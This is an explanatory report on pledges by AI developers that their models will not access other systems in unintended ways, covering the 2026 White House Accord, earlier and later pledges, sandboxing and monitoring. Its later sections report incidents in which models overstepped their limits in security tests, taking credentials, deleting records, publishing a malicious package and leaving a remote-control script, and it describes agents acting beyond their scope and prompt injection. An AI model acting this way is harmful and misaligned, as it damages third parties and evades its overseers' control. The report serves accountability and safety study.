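# Commitments by AI developers that their systems will not access other computer systems in unintended ways

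## What unintended access means, and the three ways to prevent it

Unintended access occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches or uses a computer system in a way that the AI's developer, its user or the computer system's owner did not mean to allow. It ranges from minor cases, such as an assistant reading a bank statement without being asked, to serious ones, such as a model breaking into a company's servers. On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. One clause asks the companies to ensure that their models, in the wording of Business Standard's *US AI accord*, "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". By then, three large developers had disclosed that their models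 had breached other companies' systems during safety tests. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta was the third to do so, in August, after Anthropic and OpenAI.

The word "unintended" leaves open whose intention counts. A developer, a user and a system's owner may intend different things, so an action that suits one of them can go against the wishes of another.

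### How an agent reaches other systems

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, such as a browser, a command line or another program's interface, over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers in text. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that security agencies in five countries wrote together, lists tools, outside data sources, a memory and planning procedures as the components around the model.

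A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to do things like send an email. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes how this works. The model receives a list of tools with a description of each. When a tool would help, the model writes a message addressed to it. Software outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and continues writing, and the process can repeat until the model ends its turn. Some of these actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to reverse.

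To act on somebody else's system, an agent also needs a network connection to it and usually a credential, which is either a password or a token that stands in for one and carries a list of permissions. To the system's owner, such as an airline or a bank, the agent is one more client program. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that the owner's server must identify the agent, or the person behind it, and decide what it may do. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and services.

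Credentials often give an agent far more access than its task needs. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the open issues in one code repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but a common type of token gives the agent about 40, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. *AI Identity* (2026) finds a similar problem in MCP, where an agent that has logged in to a server can use every tool there without a separate check for each. The agent may gather permissions well beyond what anyone meant to grant.

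### Three boundaries

In a hypothetical case, Ana gives an agent access to her work mailbox, a web browser and a payment card, and asks it to book her a trip to a conference in Lisbon for no more than €600. She tells it to search the mailbox only for the conference dates and her frequent-flyer number, and not to write to anyone.

**The technical boundary** is what the software lets the agent do. Ana's mail token lets the agent read, send and delete mail, and the browser opens any public website. A network rule blocks the agent from her employer's payroll server. If the agent exploited a flaw in that rule to reach the server, it would cross the technical boundary, and most people would call that hacking. Many other things could go wrong on this errand without a break-in.

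**The instruction boundary** is what the developer or user told the agent to do. Suppose the only flight under €600 lands an hour after Ana's talk begins. The agent could email the organisers from her address and ask for a later slot. Her token permits the message, but her instructions forbid it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes the same distinction between the tools an agent can invoke and what it is authorised to do. Authorisation is permission to use a system, given by someone entitled to give it. The scope of a task is the set of systems and actions that the task permits. If the agent emails the organisers, it has gone out of scope, even if they agree and Ana gets her cheap flight. As Zhou and Zhang point out, completing a task does not establish that the agent stayed within its authority.

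Ana's instructions are unusually complete. Users rarely list what is off-limits, according to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), so an agent has to infer its scope from context. A user study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), simulated this problem with a scripted day of office work and travel. The agent took 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the day's goals. The other seven looked useful but went beyond those goals. For instance, the agent phoned the airport and read the user's bank activity to help with the trip budget.

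Stating the authorised scope in an agent's prompt can reduce the number of actions it takes without being asked. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 500 harmless scenarios, with roughly 7,500 runs across four agent products. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt spelled out the scope and in 17.1% when it did not. The result is encouraging in that the agent kept to limits it could see, but the survey suggests that it may be responding to the sentence about scope without working out the limits of the task. Either way, the 0.0% rate doesn't show how the agent behaves for users who never state the scope.

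The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* calls for the user and assistant to agree on the scope of a task in advance: which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which costs and side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. In an example about a business trip to London, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before it books anything. It must then keep to the agreed scope, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, but it may ask for a wider one. The *Model Spec* describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully match it.

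**The owner's boundary** is what the owner of the other system allows. Suppose the airline's terms forbid automated agents from logging in to customer accounts, and Ana tells her agent to log in to hers anyway. The software permits it and Ana approves, but the airline does not, and Ana cannot waive the airline's rule. Amazon, for example, objected when an agent made by the AI company Perplexity used Amazon accounts at customers' request. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that a US district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 even though the customers had given permission. In August an appeals court vacated the district court's order because, on its reading, the user and not Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Access that an owner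 forbids is therefore not necessarily illegal.

Five actions on Ana's errand show how the boundaries come apart:

| What the agent does | Does the software let it? | Does Ana allow it? | Does the system's owner allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the conference dates in her mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emails the organisers to move her talk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Logs in to her airline account and buys a ticket | Yes | Yes | No |
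| Logs in to a colleague's hotel account with a password from an old email | Yes | No | No |
| Gets round the network rule to read the payroll server | Only through a flaw | No | No |

The hotel login is the awkward case because the agent uses a working password and the hotel's server records a normal visit by the colleague. But neither Ana nor the colleague nor the hotel agreed to the login. A promise about unintended access should cover this case, though a promise that a model will not "hack" might not.

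### Four causes

The same forbidden email could leave Ana's mailbox for quite different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

In an accident, the agent misunderstands the task or makes an error carrying it out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. Ana's agent might mistake a note she wrote to herself for a draft she wanted to send.

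Misconfiguration is an error by the people who set up the software. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. It also describes systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up and keep relying on the result after circumstances have changed.

In misuse, a person directs the agent to do something it should not. In one of the Directorate's scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access, so it deletes the logs. An outsider can misuse an agent by planting instructions in text that it will read, a technique known as prompt injection. For example, a fake airline notice in Ana's inbox might tell the agent to forward her passport scan. OpenAI groups prompt injection with misunderstandings because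 the model has been misled, but for assigning responsibility, the person who planted the text matters more.

The remaining cause is a model that exceeds its task on its own. The instructions were clear, the settings were as intended and nobody asked for the extra action, but the model took it because it helped to reach the goal. The Directorate's example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. Ana's agent belongs here if it had been given her ban on writing and emailed the organisers anyway.

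Distinguishing this last cause from an accident requires evidence about what the agent had read and, where records exist, how it reasoned. A well-designed test can supply some of that evidence. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) contains 30 security tasks whose goal an agent can reach only by breaking the stated scope. The agent gets each task twice in the same environment, once with no scope, to see whether it can reach the goal, and once with a written scope, to see whether it holds back. An agent that reaches the goal without a scope but stops when given one has shown restraint, whereas an agent that fails both times may lack the skill.

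Real incidents often have more than one cause. Nolan reports that in the test Meta disclosed in August, its model Muse Spark 1.1 got internet access because of a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside company. That explains how the model came to be online but not why another company's systems were then breached, so a developer that corrected only the setting would still not know why the breach happened.

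### Sandboxes, permission limits and monitoring

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. Its operators can add egress control, a set of rules on which outside addresses a program in the sandbox may contact. For Ana's agent, the list might include the airline, a hotel site and the mail server. A sandbox enforces the technical boundary in the same way whether the agent is confused or hijacked. It does little to enforce the instruction boundary, because permitted and forbidden emails go to the same mail server, and it cannot enforce the airline's terms once the airline's address is on the list. The sandbox also needs openings so the agent can book real flights, and somebody has to define them correctly.

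Permission limits restrict what an agent can do with the systems it reaches. They follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares this to the permissions on a phone, where an app must declare what it wants to use and the user must agree; an agent's weather tool, for example, doesn't need access to private emails. A read-only mail token would have turned Ana's ban on writing into a technical limit. Her other instruction, to look only for dates and a frequent-flyer number, is much harder to express as a permission, and Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) identifies some systems that have no known means of enforcement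 and rely on the agent's best efforts to comply. Ana's limits also can't keep the agent within the airline's rules unless she writes those rules into them. The airline can impose its own limits, but *AI Identity* notes that such a service often has no way to verify who delegated what to the agent.

Monitoring means recording and reviewing what an agent does, and sometimes its written reasoning, to detect or stop violations. It suits the instruction boundary best, since a reviewer can compare each action with what the user asked for. It can also reveal an attempt to cross the technical boundary, though a review after the event is too late to stop it. To detect violations of the owner's boundary, the reviewer would have to know the owner's rules, which the agent's log may not contain. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents can work faster than people can watch, that tools may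 act outside the part of the system being monitored, and that useful signals are hard to find in very long logs. It recommends denying agents write access to their logs. *Overeager Coding Agents* warns that gaps in the record also distort tests, because the verdict won't account for actions the observer misses.

Every case of unintended access therefore raises the same three questions. The first is what the developer, the user and the system's owner had promised or permitted. Ana's instructions and the airline's terms are both in writing, but many cases have less in writing. The second is how anyone would notice a violation. Ana might learn of the forbidden email only when the organisers reply, and the airline might never learn that an agent used her account. The third is what happens after a violation. Ana can revoke the token and the airline can close her account, but what the agent's developer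 has to do depends on what it promised and who can hold it to that promise.

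## The White House Accord of September 2026 and its December deadlines

The six companies made their promise in a two-page document, with the signatures on one page. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current AI models. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Trump also signed, but only the companies made commitments.

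The Accord's title can mislead because researchers usually use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far outperform people. On the day of the signing, Trump also signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the term in the Accord refers broadly to AI, so the pledge applies to the models that companies are training and selling now.

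### Four layers of control

Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls, meaning procedures and technical measures by which the company monitors its models and keeps their behaviour within set limits.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any faults.
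3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company deals with the problems they find.

Suppose a developer tests a new agent in a sandbox and wants it to contact only one practice server. The internal controls might include an egress rule that blocks every other address and an alert that goes off when the agent tries one. The internal team would check now and then that both still work, perhaps by attempting a forbidden connection itself. The outside auditor would run its own check. Both the team and the auditor would report to the board committee, which could press managers to fix a fault even if that delayed a product.

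The Accord gives only the list, with none of that detail. Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies have long used the same arrangement, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms. In each case managers run the controls, and people who don't answer to those managers test them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they left much of the detail for later.

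### The access clause, word by word

The promise about access is in the first layer. Each company is to "implement robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. (Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer wants.) The controls are also meant to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has "its models" where The Tribune has "their models", but the transcriptions of the clause otherwise agree.

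The companies promised only to "monitor" for biological and chemical threats, but they used a much stronger verb, "ensure", for unintended access to other computer systems. A company can monitor its model perfectly, recording every step of a break-in as it happens, without preventing the break-in. By promising to "ensure", the companies committed to an outcome, or at least to controls that aim at one.

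If a model got into a stranger's server despite careful precautions, the company would have broken its promise on a strict reading, which requires it to prevent such access. On a looser reading, the company promised only to put robust controls in place, and it would have kept its word if it had done so. The grammar supports the looser reading, because "implement" is what the company undertakes to do and "ensure" describes what the controls are for. The strict reading would also be very hard to satisfy with current agents, some of which still take actions that nobody requested when the user doesn't spell out the scope. But the looser reading depends on the meaning of "robust", which the Accord doesn't define, so a company could defend almost any breach by pointing to the controls it had.

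As in the case of Ana's travel agent, "unintended" doesn't specify whose intention counts. According to the Accord's opening lines, companies need controls to ensure that "their technology behaves as intended", which most naturally means as the developer intended. If "unintended" is read the same way, the clause covers the hotel login with a colleague's old password, since a developer would hardly want its travel agent to do that. It probably doesn't cover Ana's login to her own airline account, since the developer may well have built the agent to log in to accounts. Perplexity also meant its agent to use Amazon accounts. The clause would cover both the airline and Amazon logins if "unintended" included what the owner of the accessed system wants.

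Judging access by the developer's intention works better for misuse. A customer who tells a model to break into a rival's server intends the break-in, but the developer presumably doesn't, so the clause still applies. But this makes the developer the authority on its own intentions. After a breach, it could describe them in its own favor, and an outsider could dispute that account only by citing something the company had written beforehand, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*. A company with no comparable document would be harder to challenge.

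It makes more sense to read "in unintended ways" as applying to both "hack" and "access". Under that reading, a model may hack only when the people responsible have decided that it should, and only the targets they have chosen. If the phrase applied to "access" alone, the companies would have promised that their models would not hack at all. They can't have meant that, because developers routinely have models attack practice systems to test their capabilities, and security teams use them to look for flaws in their own networks.

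"Technical systems" is also undefined. The term ordinarily includes servers, websites, databases and industrial equipment. The clause isn't restricted to other people's systems, so it would also cover a model that got into its own developer's payroll server or tampered with the program that scores its tests. Accounts that an agent already has permission to use, such as Ana's mailbox, are less clear. Since "in unintended ways" can describe how an agent uses its access as well as whether it was meant to have access, the email she had forbidden could count. In that case the clause covers many trivial lapses as well as break-ins, and a company would need some way to rank them.

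Finally, the clause leaves room for dispute about when the promise applies. The half about access has no time limit, so it arguably applies from the first training run onwards. The half about monitoring covers "training and deployment", and the four layers mention neither testing nor internal use, in which a developer's own staff work with a model that may not be on sale. This omission is strange because Infosecurity Magazine had counted four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and all four started in test environments. One can argue that testing is part of training and that internal use is a kind of deployment, but a company could maintain that it had promised to monitor its models only during training and after release.

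### The task force and the December milestones

The Accord had no deadlines until December, when they were added after the companies met with a new federal task force. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), Trump announced the task force in October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The Czech news site calls it SIF. Its job is to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps its lead in AI, rather than to police the companies.

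The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports. The adoption started a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. Counted from that meeting, the window closes on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report is to evaluate risk in three areas:

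- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends;
- model control and accountability.

Unintended access could come under the first area or the last, because a model that breaks into a power company's network creates a cybersecurity problem for the company and a control problem for the model's developer.

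On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of the signatories to discuss how to carry out the Accord. The White House then issued a statement with two deadlines, which CNA (2026), a Singaporean news outlet, quotes. The companies' undertakings differ in firmness:

| Deadline | What the companies are to do | The undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "Agreed" |
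| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for implementing internal controls on alignment and access | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | "Will aim" |

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, applies "will aim" to all of the measures, but in the passages that CNA quotes, it applies only to the board meeting. Faisal credits the news site Semafor with the first report of the agreement. Unlike CNA, Faisal also reports that the companies are due to produce roadmaps for handling cybersecurity and biosecurity risks by the end of the year, and that the task force will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, instead of dealing with each firm separately.

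All four milestones are preparatory steps. The year-end deadline is for hiring an auditor, and Faisal notes that there is no date for finishing an audit or fully implementing the safeguards. A company must hire its auditor by the end of December but doesn't need minimum standards until a month later, so the auditor may start work without agreed standards to audit against. A company could meet every milestone on time and still have no working control over which systems its agents reach on 1 February 2027.

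Musk signed the September accord for xAI, but the White House's December statement lists SpaceX, his rocket company, among the firms its officials met. SpaceX had acquired xAI in February 2026, so the December list appears to name the September signatory's parent company, and Faisal counts SpaceX as one of the original six. The change could affect the fourth layer. If xAI no longer has its own board, the independent committee would have to come from SpaceX's board, whose directors also oversee its rocket and satellite businesses.

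### "Unintended" and "unexpected"

A small change of wording in the December statement could matter more than the change of name. The process that companies are to announce by 31 December covers controls to ensure that models do not access "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", where the Accord uses "unintended". The two words are close in everyday speech, but developers face cases where access is one and not the other.

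Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests of a new agent before release, and the agent leaves its scope in 20 of them. The developer publishes the figure and releases the agent. A month later, a customer's agent, asked to check a delivery date, gets into a supplier's database. Nobody intended this, so the September wording covers it. But the developer had expected something of the kind in about 2% of tasks, so it could say that the access was not unexpected and that the December wording doesn't cover it. A company could therefore excuse a violation by having predicted it, and more thorough testing would give it more violations to excuse this way.

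The new word can also cover acceptable behaviour. For example, a firm might ask a model to attack its office network, with every device in the building in scope. The model gets in through a printer that the security team had forgotten. The team did not expect this, but the exercise was meant to find such routes, and every action stayed within scope. Read literally, this would count as a failure under the December wording.

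The passage as CNA quotes it also drops the words "hack or". The loss is small because most hacking involves access, but an agent can knock a website offline by flooding it with requests without getting inside, which "hack" might cover and "access" probably doesn't. Adding "digital" helps with online accounts, which fit awkwardly under "technical systems".

The White House probably meant to paraphrase the Accord, and Faisal's own version of the December phrase refers to ways that nobody intended. The signatories' September text still stands, but the December statement describes the process due by the end of the year. A company that drafted its controls from that statement could end up with a weaker rule than the one it signed. The easiest remedy would be for each company to use the Accord's word and specify whose intention it means.

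### Joint pledges from 2023 to November 2026

AI companies had made joint promises before, but none dealt with access so directly. In July 2023, President Joe Biden's administration obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* describes them as non-binding and limited to future models more capable than those then available. The companies promised to "red-team" their systems, which means deliberately attacking or provoking them to expose dangerous abilities, including hacking and self-replication. Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* reports that they also promised to share information about safety risks and attempts to get round safeguards. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments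 from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round in September 2023. Saenz (2023), *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*, lists Nvidia, Adobe, IBM, Palantir and Salesforce among the eight.

The next joint pledge came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* counts 16 signatories from several regions, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They promised to publish outlines of how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. That is a stronger promise than any in the Accord, which does not commit developers to holding back a model. But it applies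 only in extreme cases, so a developer could still release a model that occasionally accesses other people's systems in unintended ways if the developer considers the risk tolerable.

Six weeks after the Accord, on 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, had been the target of OpenAI's agents in July. The US government did not sign, and Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the Accord's six companies that did.

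The table shows where the Accord's signatories, and two large companies that stayed out of it, stood on each pledge:

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | July | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | July | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | September | Not among the first 16 | Yes | No |
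| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | July | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | July | Yes | No | No |

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) fills some of the Accord's gaps. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". The Accord mentions neither shutdown nor internal use. The commitment covers only operations within the developer's control, so it would not apply to a copy of a model that somebody else runs on their own computers. Others can always run their own copies of an "open-weight" model, because its developer has published the numbers that make it work. The declaration deals with these models separately. Developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they don't promise any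 particular remedy.

The Accord's auditor examines a company's controls, whereas the independent evaluators in the Paris text examine the models themselves. All the Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which the Accord does not require. The developers' duty to support outside evaluation is weaker. It applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves a reluctant company considerable discretion.

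The declaration is most useful on incident reporting. Under the Accord, a company that discovers a breach has to fix it but needn't tell anyone outside. The Paris signatories discussed sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" among companies, among governments, and between the two. The text doesn't define an AI control incident, but it is presumably one in which a model escapes or defies its developer's limits. The wording is again weak, since the signatories don't promise to report incidents and only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

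The four pledges would apply differently if an agent got out of its sandbox during a pre-release test and logged in to another company's server. Under the 2023 commitments, the developer should already have tested for hacking ability and should share what it learns about the risk. Under the Seoul pledge, the developer would have to stop only if it judged the risk too great to mitigate. Only the Accord treats the login itself as something that should not have happened, provided that its clause includes testing. The Paris pledge adds a means of stopping the agent, and perhaps a report to others who might be affected next. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four, so their commitments cover most of this sequence on paper.

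### The case for a voluntary pledge and the case against

The signatories' main argument is that the accord should give people confidence in AI. In a post reproduced by The Western Journal, Zuckerberg called it significant that the leader of every major American lab had committed to robust controls and several layers of review, and said this should reassure people that the technology will work as intended. The argument has some merit beyond public relations. Controls and auditors cost money and can delay a release, so a company that adopts them alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. Each company gives up less if six competitors adopt them together.

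Trump emphasized the companies' self-interest. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he called the Accord "morally binding" and said that the companies themselves are at stake if something goes wrong and that they will be "policing each other". At the same event, House Speaker Mike Johnson described the Accord as a statement of principles that sets out expectations. The administration prefers this approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

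The Mondaq commentary makes a better argument for the Accord's design. Developers know things about their models that regulators don't, and a law that prescribed each technical safeguard might soon be obsolete. A duty to have effective controls, and to let qualified outsiders test them, would probably stay useful for longer. A company also has strong financial reasons to release a model quickly, even when tests have turned up unresolved risks. The board committee lets the people who found those risks bypass the managers who want to release the model, which a technical rule could not do. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, also sees the Accord as a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions unanswered.

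Critics can point to many omissions in the Accord, most of which are listed in the same Mondaq commentary. The Accord has no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise the companies. It sets no qualifications or independence rules for auditors, specifies no test methods, and does not require audit findings to be published. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor, and the Accord does not say what the board committee should do about a serious finding. A company that ignored the Accord entirely would face no direct legal consequence, although US regulators can sometimes act against businesses that mislead customers with their public promises.

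These gaps especially weaken the idea that the companies will police each other, because they would have to know about each other's failures. Under the Accord, reports of a failure go to the company's own board committee and don't have to go any further. The public knows about the breaches at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI because somebody disclosed them, and the Accord gives nobody a reason to disclose the next one. Trump's argument that a company's future is at stake also depends on failures becoming public. If an agent gets into a small firm's server and the firm never notices, the developer's reputation doesn't suffer. A duty to report breaches to the other signatories would make the argument much stronger without requiring a regulator.

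The lack of a test method is easier to excuse, because there is no agreed way to measure how often an agent will leave its scope in real use, and any method the companies chose in September might have been a poor one. Their plan to develop standards together is reasonable if they follow it through, but the Accord gives outsiders no way to find out whether they have. Each company could set its January minimum at whatever level it already meets, and unless the companies publish their minimums, nobody can compare them.

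Supporters and critics also disagree about what the pledge will lead to. The companies accepted in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and the Mondaq commentary suggests that the Accord may matter more as a model for legislation than as a pledge. Congress could take the four layers and add the missing standards. But the history since 2023 gives reason for doubt. The Biden administration presented its commitments as a step toward regulation, and the Center for AI Safety hoped they would lead to something binding. Three years later, four of the seven original signatories signed another voluntary document at the White House. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that such pledges replace laws instead of preparing for them.

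The milestones will provide some early evidence on this. If one company names its auditor in December and publishes minimum standards in January that define "unintended", legislators would have specific text to copy, and it would be awkward for the other five companies to do less.

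## Security tests that reached real companies: Anthropic, Meta and Google

By the time the six companies signed the Accord, four had confirmed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed sandbox in July and attacked Hugging Face. The test environments at Anthropic, Meta and Google had live internet connections that they should not have had, so the models could reach outside systems without escaping.

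All three developers used the same outside firm, Irregular, which builds practice networks and has models attack them before release to find out how much the models could help an attacker. ComplexDiscovery reports that the Tel Aviv company, formerly Pattern Labs, raised money in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million. Anthropic's tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the tester hides secret information, the flag, on a practice machine and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The Claude models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

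### What each developer disclosed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for incidents in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents. It told Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

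Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it in about an hour, before PyPI's own security system removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them, but the model entered the live database of one of those firms. The third incident involved a model that Anthropic uses for internal research. It lost contact with its practice target, looked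 for other targets and broke into a real company, where it downloaded files and left a script for remote control.

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's systems. The model gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a summary of press coverage.

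Meta's case became public on 5 August. Meta said its model had exploited a vulnerability at another company after Irregular mistakenly left the model with internet access (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta did not name the victim or the exact model. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*, the news site The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's systems.

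Google confirmed its case on 18 September. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model mistook the sites for part of the test. Google added that it stopped after determining that they belonged to real companies, and that it caused no damage. Across all the developers' cases, the models got in mostly by basic means, such as weak or exposed passwords.

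| Model | Date of test | Who discovered the breach | Made public | Did the model stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later | Anthropic, July | 30 July | No, in any of four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | Anthropic, July | 30 July | No, the session ran out of time |
| Anthropic's research model | April 2026 or later | Anthropic, July | 30 July | Yes, after breaking in |
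| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January 2026 | Anthropic, August | 9 September | It tried to abandon the task, then broke in |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Not in Meta's statement | Irregular | 5 August | Not in Meta's statement |
| Gemini (Google), version not named | May 2026 | Irregular, by late July | 18 September | Yes, after entering three companies |

The number of victims is probably smaller than the developers' separate counts suggest. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that models from several of its clients attacked the same real domain, whose name matched that of the fictional company. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a case of this kind on 4 August. Several of the world's most capable models may therefore have attacked the same poorly protected business.

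No victim is publicly known to have raised the alarm, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusion. The developers could therefore choose when to disclose. Anthropic published six days after finding its first three cases, while Meta and Google spoke after journalists had the story. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all affected developers in late July, so Google waited about seven weeks. Google said it saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. That argument is weak because Gemini stopped only after it had entered three companies.

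Anthropic's July review missed the January case because the AI agent searching the records overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff found the case in August, when they came across those transcripts while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. The wider scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. Its November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is separate from that investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

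### How a sandbox contains a program

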